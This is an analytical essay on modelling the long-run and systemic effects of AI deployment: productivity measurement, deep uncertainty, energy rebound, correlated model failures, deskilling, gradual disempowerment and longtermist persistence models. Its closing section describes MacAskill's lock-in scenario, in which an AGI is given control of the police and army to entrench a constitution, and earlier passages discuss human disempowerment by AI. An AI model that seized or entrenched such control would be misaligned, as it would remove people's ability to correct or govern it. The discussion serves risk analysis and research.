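# Modelling the systemic and long-run consequences of AI deployment under deep uncertainty

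## What a consequence model is and what makes uncertainty deep

Anyone who deploys or regulates an AI system acts on some view of what will follow. A hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant expects to miss fewer tumours, and a legislature that restricts companion chatbots expects less harm to children. Such views sometimes rest on a large simulation, but more often they rest on a paragraph in a memo. The methods for building and judging them come from economics, engineering and, above all, policy analysis. Policy analysts have long had to advise on armies, water supply and climate using models that nobody could check against the outcome.

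A consequence model is any explicit account, in words or equations, of what would follow from an action compared with an alternative. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of very long-term planning, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) divide the contents of such a model into four parts: the actions open to the decision-maker, the uncertain factors outside their control, the relationships that determine what future these actions and factors produce, and the measures by which people rank the resulting futures.

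### The alternative is part of the answer

The comparison in the definition is easy to omit, but omitting it changes the numbers. For example, a software engineer works six hours a day. Without AI, she takes an hour to write a piece of code and an hour to write a piece of documentation, and she produces three of each. An AI assistant then halves the time she needs for code but doesn't speed up documentation. If a day's work is worth (√c + √d)², where c and d are the numbers of pieces of code and documentation, a mix of the two is worth more than the same number of pieces of one kind. The engineer now does best to shift towards code, because it takes less time than before. She spends four hours writing eight pieces of code and two hours writing two pieces of documentation.

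| What is compared | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to produce the old output (3 code, 3 documentation) | 6 | 4.5 | 1.33 times |
| Hours to produce the new output (8 code, 2 documentation) | 10 | 6 | 1.67 times |
| Value of the day she would actually choose | 12 | 18 | 1.5 times |

The figures are invented, but METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines the three ratios in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026). For an employer who wants to know what the assistant added to the firm's output, the relevant ratio is 1.5. The higher figure wrongly assumes that without AI the engineer would have spent ten hours writing eight pieces of code by hand.

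Published estimates have this problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 work transcripts from seven of the organisation's technical staff, with a language model judging how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but the author judged the true gain in productivity to be substantially lower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave the same warning about its estimate of the engineering effort behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because some of that code would have cost too much for anyone to write by hand. Estimates can also be too low. Windfall Trust's *Mismeasuring productivity and agents* points to a 17% gain that Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 using the old mix of tasks. By this reasoning that figure is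 too low, although METR found another bias in the same estimate that pushes it up.

### Predicting, exploring and ruling out

How accurate a model has to be depends on what it is used for, and prediction requires the most accuracy. If a firm will buy the assistant only for a gain above 1.4, even a sophisticated model is no help if it cannot distinguish 1.33 from 1.5. The model's error has to be smaller than the difference that would change the decision, and someone has to have checked that it is. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, observed that very large simulations written with primitive tools had been enormously successful for wind tunnels and nuclear explosions, because engineers could test the output against experiments. Simulations of war had no such record, since nobody can stage a world war several times to check which model is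 right.

For such cases, Bankes proposed exploring many models instead of looking for one correct model. A single run then shows only what follows if its assumptions hold. The analyst varies the assumptions, collects many runs into an ensemble, and looks for conclusions that hold across it. No single run has to be right, but the ensemble has to be wide enough to contain something close to what will happen. Bankes conceded that nobody can examine every plausible model. Analysts use judgement to choose which ones to run, and they cannot include a future that nobody has conceived of, a condition known as unawareness.

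A model that is plainly wrong can also rule an option out, if its users know in which direction it is wrong. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) gives the example of JANUS, a combat simulation in which a new weapon works as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident. Real combat is harsher, so an exotic weapon that performs poorly in JANUS will do even worse in the field, and the army can reject it. Good performance in JANUS doesn't show that a weapon will work in real combat. Similarly, suppose a bank tests a customer-service agent on simulated customers who never lie and whose records are complete. If the agent grants refunds that it should refuse, the bank has enough reason to keep it away from real customers. A test without such errors would not be enough reason to deploy it.

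The knowledge that reality is harsher has to come from outside the model. Hodges warns against the shortcut of making the model's own numbers more realistic and checking whether the conclusion gets stronger. That check is sound when only the numbers are in doubt, but not when the model is wrong in some other way.

Hodges's warning rests on a distinction that matters for nearly every model of AI. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers put into a model whose form is taken as given. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form itself, meaning which variables and links it should contain. In the example above, the speed of AI-assisted coding is a parameter, and whether the engineer rearranges her day is a matter of structure. An analyst who holds the engineer's output fixed will never find a gain above 2, even if coding takes no time at all, because three hours of documentation remain.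 But if she can rearrange her day, an assistant that cuts coding time to a quarter multiplies the value of her work by 2.5. That is outside the range of 1 to 2 that the analyst would report after trying every possible coding speed. Hodges wrote that many modelling papers read as if only the parameters were in doubt, when a little questioning shows that the relationships are too.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

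In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty", now called Knightian uncertainty, for situations too unusual for anyone to form such a group. A company whose software has transcribed a million phone calls can treat errors in the next thousand as a risk. A government trying to predict how AI agents will affect the middle class over twenty years has no similar past cases to count. Knight added that people facing this kind of uncertainty still express their opinions as odds and feel the same way about them as about any other odds, so an expert's stated probability is poor evidence that anyone could have measured it.

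Deep uncertainty is a wider idea. The standard definition comes from RAND, an American policy research institute, and the current version is in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. On this definition uncertainty is deep when the experts, or the people with a stake in a decision, have no answer or no shared answer to at least one of three questions:

1. Which conceptual model describes how the main forces in the system are related?
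2. Which probability distributions fit the model's main variables and parameters?
3. How much is each possible outcome worth compared with the others?

Knight's distinction concerns probabilities, while RAND's definition also covers the structure of the model and the values used to judge its results. It includes disagreement too, so a decision can be deeply uncertain even when everyone involved feels sure.

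One AI question that meets all three conditions is whether governments should let firms replace white-collar staff with AI agents as soon as the agents can do the work. In February 2026 the investment analysts Citrini Research, with Alap Shah, published a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, responded with a report by Frank Flight. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) sets out both sides.

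Citrini and Flight disagree about the model. Citrini describes a loop that nothing stops, in which firms lay people off, spend the savings on more AI and so lay off more, while the former employees stop spending and default on their mortgages. Flight treats AI as a productivity gain like earlier ones, which lowers prices and raises real incomes. He also includes a limit that Citrini does not, which is that mass automation would drive up the price of computing, and firms would keep workers wherever computing cost more than labour.

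They also disagree about likelihood. Flight cited an 11% annual rise in job postings for software engineers and a survey in which daily use of generative AI at work was steady. This is fair evidence against a collapse already under way in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028. Flight himself remarked that economists struggle to forecast employment two months ahead.

The dispute over values would remain even if everyone adopted Flight's model. Lichtenberg also reports that Bank of America analysts found recent productivity gains going to profits while labour's share of US output fell. Better data cannot settle whether a richer economy with a smaller share for wages counts as a success.

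RAND contrasts its methods with "predict-then-act" analysis, which begins with a forecast and picks the best action for it. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on prediction under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. RAND has an interest in this argument because it developed the rival approach, robust decision making, which looks for plans that do acceptably across many futures. But the point holds for the dispute over white-collar work. A forecaster who wanted a single unemployment figure for 2028 would have had to assume either the spiral or the productivity gain before starting, and that choice would have largely determined the figure.

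### What falls outside

Every model leaves out some effects, and the model boundary is the line between those and the effects it represents. When METR timed programmers with and without AI, some of them said that the quality of the finished work also differed, for instance in how many tests they wrote. That difference falls outside the boundary of a model that counts only hours. Such omissions are seldom random, and Bankes noted a strong tendency to model in detail whatever can be modelled well and to ignore the rest, which biases the results towards what is easy to represent.

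An externality is a gain or loss that falls on someone outside a decision and that the decision-maker has no incentive to count. Suppose an engineer uses an AI assistant to write a patch for a free software project in half the time, and a volunteer who maintains the project spends an extra hour finding the mistakes in it. The engineer's employer records a saving. An analyst could count the volunteer's hour too, but the employer has little reason to pay for that analysis, and regulation does not necessarily give it one. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that developers whose legal duties grow with the assessed risk of their product will try to push that risk onto downstream users and intermediaries. The working paper bases this claim on general complex-systems theory and has no data on AI firms, so the claim is best read as a hypothesis about incentives.

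A systemic effect arises when many AI deployments interact with institutions, markets or each other. Citrini's spiral, if it were real, would be an example. One firm that replaces its analysts with AI cuts its costs and barely affects national spending, but if ten thousand firms do the same, they might be laying off one another's customers. Testing a single AI system, however thoroughly, could not detect this effect.

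### Why AI deployment is a hard case

Unlike bridges and vaccines, whose effects are also uncertain, AI tools change while people study them. In a trial with data from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. By the time it began a second trial that August, the tools had changed. METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. Survey respondents also told METR (2026) that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. Such self-reports have proved too optimistic before, and METR suspects that these are too high. But an analyst who had built the 2025 slowdown into a ten-year model would have had the sign of the effect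 wrong within about a year.

The second trial also had problems because programmers had adapted to AI. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and a growing share of programmers would not agree to do half their work without it, at least for $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most, and METR concluded that its figures were a poor guide to the real effect. A consequence model needs an alternative to compare with, and here the alternative was becoming harder to observe because programmers did not want to work without AI.

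Past cases are few, and they conflict. Flight's confidence rests on a few precedents, from the steam engine to the internet, in which new technology eventually raised incomes. His critics cite a period from the same history, the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries in Britain, when output per head grew while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period the Engels' pause. A handful of technologies on that scale, each with effects that are open to dispute, is not a group of instances in Knight's sense.

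Lastly, a forecast can alter what it forecasts. Citrini said its memo was not a prediction. *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026), published on the Monday after the memo appeared, noted this but still named the memo as the main reason for that day's heavy selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more careful and called the dip perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Both are journalists' readings of a few days' trading, and share prices move for many reasons. If they are right, investors mistook an exploration for a prediction and sold, which made a small part of the memo's imagined future happen two years early. Official forecasts can also alter what they forecast. When a regulator sorts AI systems into risk classes, Paz expects developers to split or relabel their products to stay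 in the lower ones. A year later, the regulator may count fewer high-risk systems even though harm has not fallen.

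## Tracing effects through connected systems

Paz expects developers to relabel their products to escape a regulator's high-risk class. Reading the rule would not reveal this effect, so someone has to ask how developers will respond. Tracing consequences mostly means asking such questions in a sensible order and knowing when to stop.

### Listing effects and deciding where to stop

Suppose a parcel company buys an AI route planner that cuts fuel per parcel by 10%. The direct effect, which would occur even if nobody changed their behaviour, is a smaller fuel bill. The analyst then lists the responses of users, competitors and institutions. The company may lower its prices, and customers may then order more. Rivals may buy the same planner, and a city with more vans on its streets may start charging for van parking.

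The next step is to trace feedback loops, in which an effect changes its own cause. More orders put more parcels on each street, so each parcel costs less to deliver and prices can fall again, which amplifies the original change. But more vans also mean more traffic, which raises delivery costs and dampens the change. Paz proposes that regulators map such loops, and the conflicts of interest behind them, instead of sorting AI systems into fixed risk classes.

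The chain of effects has no natural end. Cheaper delivery affects high-street shops, which affects rents, which affects the city's budget. The analyst has to stop somewhere. The difference between the full effect and the part she traced is called the truncation error, and it depends on her rule for stopping.

| Rule | Stop when | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The next effect is small compared with the direct one | Small effects that add up, and loops that fade slowly |
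| Plausibility | The next link is unlikely or has no evidence behind it | Unlikely effects with very large consequences |
| Relevance to the choice | No remaining effect could change which option is best | Effects that matter for a later decision |

Leaving out effects below a certain size works well when effects die away quickly. If each round of responses is half as large as the one before, the direct effect and the next two rounds make up 88% of the total. If each round is 90% as large, they make up only 27%. Leaving out many separate small effects can also miss a lot, since thirty effects that are each 2% as large as the direct one add up to 60% of it if they all act in the same direction.

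A rule that excludes implausible effects can fail even when every step leading to an effect looks likely. A chain of five links, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, has a 33% chance of holding. An analyst who excludes anything below 50% will leave this chain out. But if the chain ends in a loss ten times the direct gain, the expected loss is more than three times the gain.

For a single decision, relevance is the best of these rules because it ties the effort to the choice. If the planner saves the company €1 million a year, the analyst can stop once she has shown that the remaining effects cannot cost the company that much. But this requires an upper limit on effects she has not traced, and under deep uncertainty that limit may be little more than a guess. A limit on the company's costs also doesn't apply to the city's, so whoever reuses the model has to set the boundary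 again.

### Three levels of effect on emissions

*Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation*, by Kaack, Donti and colleagues, divides AI's effects on greenhouse gas emissions into three levels, a scheme widely used in research on the subject. Computing-related effects come from making and running the hardware. Immediate application effects come from what people use AI for, such as heating a building more efficiently or finding oil faster. System-level effects come from wider changes in behaviour and the economy, for instance if self-driving cars draw people away from trains.

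Systemic effects, the third level, get the least attention. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, 523 of them on the environment. Of the environmental studies, 58% dealt with applications and only 11% with systemic effects. Among the application studies, 92% were positive about AI, compared with 53% of the systemic ones. These percentages count papers rather than measure environmental impact, so they don't show that AI is bad for the environment. But researchers often study applications designed to save energy, so the favourable majority is partly a result of what they chose to study.

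The third level is also the hardest to measure. A data centre can meter its electricity use, and a factory can compare its fuel bills before and after installing an AI controller. But researchers cannot observe the same economy without AI, and changes in travel or shopping take years and have many causes. Lynn Kaack, the scheme's lead author, warned in Mila's *Is AI good or bad for the climate?* that the effects easiest to measure are not necessarily the largest.

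Figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) suggest she is right. According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Known applications of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if the obstacles to using them disappear, but economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% that year. This extra demand could therefore cancel the savings, though both figures are projections and the IEA expects energy policy to matter far more than either. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, simulated all three levels together and found that AI raises emissions on balance.

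Companies also choose which effects to count. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) estimates that nine products, including fuel-efficient routing in Google Maps, helped others avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. Google estimated the reduction for each product separately and added them up. A year earlier, the list had five products, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). The current list does not include advertising, although Carmeno and colleagues name targeted advertising as a likely way for AI to increase consumption. The estimate may be accurate for those nine products, but it does not measure the net effect of all Google's products on emissions.

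### The rebound effect

The best-known systemic effect on energy is rebound, in which saving energy on each task leads people to do more tasks. Suppose better chips cut the energy an AI task needs by 30%, and the lower cost leads users to run 60% more tasks. Total energy use then rises by 12%, because 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12. In general, if energy per task falls by a fraction η, total use stays the same when the number of tasks rises by η/(1 − η), which is about 43% in this example.

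Economists usually express rebound as the share of the expected saving that does not occur. In this example, energy use rises by 12% instead of falling by 30%, so the rebound is 42/30, or 140%. A rebound above 100% is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Below 100%, efficiency still saves energy. If tasks rose by only 20%, energy use would fall by 16% and the rebound would be 47%. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites earlier long-run, economy-wide estimates of 50% and, for Spain, 87%, which are large but still leave a saving.

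AI has become far more efficient, but its energy use has grown. Gomes (2025), in *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint*, reported that the energy for a median text prompt to Google's Gemini fell 33-fold in twelve months. Google's total electricity use grew by 27% in 2024 and, according to Axios, by 37% in 2025. Worldwide, the IEA found that data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025, while the energy for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year.

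These figures are weaker evidence of rebound than they look. A median doesn't reflect the heaviest prompts, and the IEA notes that video generation and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. If one prompt in a hundred comes to need 1,000 times as much energy as the rest, the average rises 11-fold without changing the median. More importantly, rebound is only the growth that efficiency caused, so measuring it requires comparing the real world with one that has the same new AI models but less efficient chips.

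Prices offer a way to estimate that alternative. Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by Bain, a consulting firm, in which the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level. How much of that growth the lower price caused depends on the price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If prices fall in step with energy per task, an elasticity above one means total energy use rises.

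*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated a short-run price elasticity just above one, using daily price differences between companies that serve the same model on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. With an elasticity of 1.1, for example, halving the price would roughly double use, so most of the growth that Bain found would have to come from something else, such as better models or agents that take on longer jobs. Even 1.1 is probably too high for the market as a whole, because some users just switched suppliers. The response could be larger over several years, since firms need time to build products around cheap AI. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also found that overall demand responds weakly to price, but that some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose sharply.

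This matters for policy because, if efficiency caused most of the growth, more efficient chips will not reduce energy use and may increase it. If better models caused it, demand would have grown anyway and efficient chips have held energy use down. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) provides a precedent for the second case, citing figures that show data centres' workload grew by 340% while their energy use grew by 20% to 70%. On current evidence, efficiency has not stopped AI's energy use from growing, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the growth.

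Rebound can also occur in the industries that use AI. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, estimated this effect for the United States from the share of each sector's energy use tied to jobs that AI could change. They then made 10,000 random draws of efficiency gains and rebounds from ranges in the literature. At full adoption, commercial buildings would save about 65 TWh a year, while industry would use about 365 TWh more and transport about 330 TWh more. The net rise would be around 630 TWh a year, with a 90% range from 150 to 1,200. For comparison, American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023.

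The result depends heavily on how strongly each sector's customers are assumed to respond to lower costs. He and colleagues multiply each sector's rebound by a factor for this response, which they set between 0.3 and 0.7 for commercial buildings and between 1.5 and 2.5 for industry and transport. Energy use starts to rise at a factor of about 0.8, so these ranges largely determine in advance which sectors save energy. The ranges are reasonable, because lower costs increase demand for freight much more than demand for offices. But they come from technologies such as ride-hailing, and He and colleagues say that no AI-specific estimates of rebound exist yet for these sectors. Their study is good evidence that energy planners who look only at data centres may be missing the larger effect, but much weaker evidence for the 630 TWh figure.

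### Effects that appear only at scale

Rebound can at least be measured in electricity use, but other systemic effects are harder to see, and regulators do not agree on what to call them. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models that can spread widely and do serious damage. The EU's code of practice for such models (2025) follows this definition and names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for harms from widespread use, including effects on jobs and human autonomy. The difference matters because tests of a single model can reveal an ability to help with cyberattacks but not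 the effects of widespread use.

**Correlated failure** can occur when many institutions use the same model, or models that make the same mistakes. Suppose ten banks screen payments with AI, and each has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use one model and it fails everywhere at once, the chance is 5%. The expected number of failures is 0.5 a year in both cases, so an auditor who checks the banks one at a time will see no difference.

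*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors on four-option questions would match a third of the time. Buying models from different suppliers therefore gives less protection against shared errors than it seems to. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms use a single model in any given month. The main doubt is whether any model is used widely enough, for long enough, to bring down many institutions together. In Demirer and colleagues' data, no model dominated all uses, and the leader usually changed within months. Shared errors on test questions are also weak evidence that banks would fail simultaneously, because banks have other checks.

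**Loss of skills** begins when people practise less because AI does part of their work. Their unaided performance declines, they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, and trainees may never learn the skill. A hospital could then be unable to go back to working without AI. The best evidence is from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. After the introduction, doctors found at least one growth in 22.4% of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4% before. Carmeno and colleagues also cite preliminary studies in which heavy users of chatbots were less mentally engaged and remembered less.

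The Polish study was not a randomised trial, and it covered only about three months on either side of the change. The patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. The decline can also harm patients only when doctors work without AI or need to correct it, so patients could still be better off overall. A decline that continued for years would be much more worrying, but a six-month study cannot show whether that happens.

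**Gradual disempowerment** is the claim that people could lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which introduced the term, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. Competition pushes them to keep replacing people, and those who gain from the change can use their wealth to influence the rules. People may become unable to reverse the process, which would be a form of lock-in.

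There is some evidence for the early steps. Most of the distributional studies that Carmeno and colleagues reviewed expect AI to shift income from labour to capital and weaken workers' bargaining power. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs that users were giving up their own judgement. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, although the potential for disempowerment appeared to be growing. That study concerns individuals, however, while the claim is about institutions. The main doubt is whether economic weakness leads to political weakness. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would need to show that voting and law also lose their force once the economy no longer needs people. So far they have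 argued that this could happen, but they have no measurements showing that it is happening.

### Who caused the harm

Even when a systemic harm is obvious, it can be hard to say who caused it. Suppose 400 investment funds use the same AI model, and one morning its output leads them all to sell. The market crashes, as it would have if only 300 had sold. Under the usual test of causation, a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without them. If any one fund had held back, the other 399 would still have crashed the market, so no fund counts as a cause under this test, even though together they caused the whole loss.

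One remedy is to judge each fund by what it could have expected beforehand. Suppose a fund knows only that between 200 and 399 others will sell, with every number equally likely. Its sale triggers the crash only if exactly 299 others sell, which has a 1 in 200 chance. If a crash costs €10 billion, the sale has an expected cost of €50 million. But this calculation needs a probability for each number of sellers, and under deep uncertainty those probabilities may not be available.

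Delay makes attribution harder still. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been on the market ten months earlier. If doctors' skills decline over five years, the products that contributed will be off the market by the time a hospital notices, and its staff, patients and equipment will have changed too. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that harms from AI often lack clear boundaries, for example when psychological harm builds up slowly in a vulnerable group. As a result, Mengesha writes, companies do too little to make the wider system safer, because a company that slows down to do so bears the cost itself while the benefit is spread over everyone.

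Paz therefore recommends that regulators ask how several causes combined to produce a harm, and what would have happened under a different rule, instead of looking for the one model that caused it. For example, a regulator deciding whether to let all 400 funds rely on one model can compare a market in which they do with one in which they don't, without first deciding which fund to blame. This approach doesn't settle who should pay after a crash.

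## Tracing effects through time

A regulator comparing two rules also has to ask how long the difference between them would last. Suppose a country passes a law requiring AI companies to report serious accidents. The law stops making a difference if a later government repeals it, or once the country would have passed a similar law anyway, for instance after a scandal. The analyst needs to estimate the yearly chance that either of these happens.

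### Constant decay

The simplest assumption is that an effect has the same chance of ending each year. If that chance is 1%, then 37% of the effect is expected to remain after 100 years and about 0.004% after 1,000. If it is 0.01%, 90% is expected to remain after 1,000 years. The expected total over all years is roughly the yearly effect divided by the yearly chance of ending. A law that prevents five deaths a year would therefore be expected to prevent about 500 in total if the chance is 1%, and about 50,000 if it is 0.01%. This calculation covers only how long the effect lasts. How much people should care about later effects is the separate question of discounting.

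Analysts rarely know the annual rate at which an effect fades, and using an average instead can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose 1% and 0.01% are equally likely. The average rate, about 0.5%, would leave 0.6% of the effect after 1,000 years. But the lower rate would leave 90% and the higher rate almost nothing, so the expected share is 45%. Because a law that has survived for 1,000 years almost certainly has the lower rate, an uncertain rate works like one that falls over time.

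### Tarsney's model

The same arithmetic is central to the dispute over longtermism, the view that people should act mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future. That future could contain vastly more people than the present, but the further ahead it lies, the less anyone can predictably change it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney built a model to compare these two tendencies.

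He considers two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries are the near-term benchmark, and he estimates that they would provide 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life. The alternative is research on preventing pandemics that could destroy civilisation. He works out its value in three steps:

1. The research raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists 1,000 years from now by a small amount, p. Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise this chance by one percentage point if it worked on nothing else for the whole period. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.
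2. From then on, events that cancel the difference occur at a constant yearly rate, r. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if humans had died out, another species might have built a civilisation in their place. The chance that no such event has occurred after t years is e^(−rt).
3. The civilisation produces V(t) QALYs in year t. If people stay on Earth, V stays at 6 billion, Tarsney's estimate for today. If they settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and V grows with the number of stars inside it.

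The expected benefit of the research is then p × ∫V(t)e^(−rt)dt, taken until the Earth becomes uninhabitable or the last stars burn out. For a civilisation that stays on Earth, the integral is close to V/r, so the benefit is about 0.00012/r QALYs. This exceeds the benchmark only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one in 80 million a year. With space settlement, r need only be below 0.000135, or about one in 7,400 a year. The table gives the benefit of the research as a multiple of the benchmark.

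| Yearly rate of cancelling events | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.01% | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.012 | 47 million |

The last column rises so steeply because the integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴. Making r ten times lower therefore makes the research about 10,000 times more valuable while settlers are spreading through the galaxy, compared with only ten times on Earth.

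Tarsney thinks the true rate could well be below the space threshold, though this is far from obvious. He considers the Earth-bound threshold extremely demanding, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves could alone exceed it. But he deliberately chose most inputs to be unfavourable to longtermism. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and the future Solar System held 100 times as much value as Earth does today, the Earth-bound threshold would rise to 0.006 a year.

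Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the rate, r. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle space and, given that they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is no more than one in a million, the research is worth at least 47 times the benchmark. Someone who simply maximises expected value should fund it, but nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario in which the money still has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference. Many people doubt that anyone should base decisions on such small probabilities. Tarsney concludes that the difficulty of predicting the far future is a "serious" problem for longtermism but "not fatal".

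The model counts a surviving civilisation as better than none for as long as it survives. This is a weakness for AI policy, because a civilisation could last while alternating between good and terrible governments. Tarsney says this possibility deserves investigation. He also expects reforms of institutions or values to have a higher r than preventing extinction, because later generations can undo them or would have made them anyway. An AI reporting law is a reform of this kind.

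### The washout argument

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that effects more than a billion years away should carry no weight. One of his arguments is that nobody can tell which actions would help over such a period, a problem known as cluelessness. In his negligibility argument, he grants that people can tell but argues that the expected benefit is still far too small to matter.

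A donation today can create a trillion good lives in a billion years only if a long sequence of events continues without failing. If the sequence has a 50% chance of failing each century, the chance that it lasts is less than one in a number with a million zeros. Schwitzgebel also tries much more generous figures. He supposes a 1% chance that humanity, if it survives the next 10,000 years, nearly eliminates the risk of extinction and makes good values permanent, with a 1% chance of losing these gains every million years after that. The chance of keeping them for a billion years is still 0.004%, and including the initial 1% makes it about one in 2.3 million. One person's donation would then have only a tiny chance of affecting the outcome.

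A tiny expected benefit is still more than zero, so Schwitzgebel needs a further argument for ignoring it. He argues that thinking about such remote effects takes effort and invites overconfidence, and that these drawbacks outweigh any likely gain. He concludes that people should leave the effects out of their decisions, even to break a tie.

The best reply is that he treats the rate as known. Suppose an analyst is almost certain that the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, but sees a one-in-a-million chance that the rate is only one in ten billion a year. The chance that the chain lasts a billion years is then about one in 1.1 million, which is small but enormously larger than his first figure. Tarsney sees no clear reason to rule out even lower rates. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (Chappell 2022), a reply to an earlier version of the argument, suggests two ways the risk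 of extinction could fall that far. People could spread across many star systems, or a friendly AI with godlike powers could stop them from doing grave harm.

Schwitzgebel answers, in a 2023 draft of his paper, that people should lower their credence sharply each time the promised benefit grows tenfold. If the probability falls a hundredfold each time, larger benefits add less and less to the total. This is a sensible response to a stranger who promises ever larger sums, since a liar can name any sum. It is less convincing for decay rates, because nobody knows how durable a civilisation could become. So compounding alone doesn't show that the benefit is negligible, but the reply relies on the kind of small, unmeasured probability that Tarsney worries about.

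For many decisions, the billion-year limit makes little difference. With space settlement and a rate of 0.001% a year, Tarsney's research is worth 33,000 times the benchmark, and 99% of that benefit comes within about a million years. Schwitzgebel would need a much earlier cut-off to overturn this result. He suspects one exists between a thousand and a billion years, but he doesn't say where. He supports work on AI risk for its possible effects over the next several hundred years.

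### Lock-in as the exception

Lock-in is the exception to constant decay. A locked-in state is very hard or impossible to leave, so its yearly chance of ending is close to zero or falls towards zero. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a short hold on power could become permanent. A government could secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on.

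If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each of these periods, it has a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, which is more than 10,000 years. If it had a 10% chance of losing power in every decade, it would have practically no chance of lasting that long. If the chance of losing power also halved with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government would have an 81% chance of never losing it.

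MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work, could make **entrenched institutions** possible. The founders of a state could train an AGI to enforce their constitution and give it control of the police and army. They could store copies in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still followed the same goals. Past rulers couldn't do this because they died and their successors wanted other things. Schwitzgebel objects that a system this rigid might fail when it met a problem nobody had foreseen. MacAskill expects advanced AI to foresee most shocks, and new inventions to become rarer as fewer remain to be made. Even so, the AGI would have to apply the constitution to cases its founders never imagined, and perfect copying does not ensure that it would do so as they intended.

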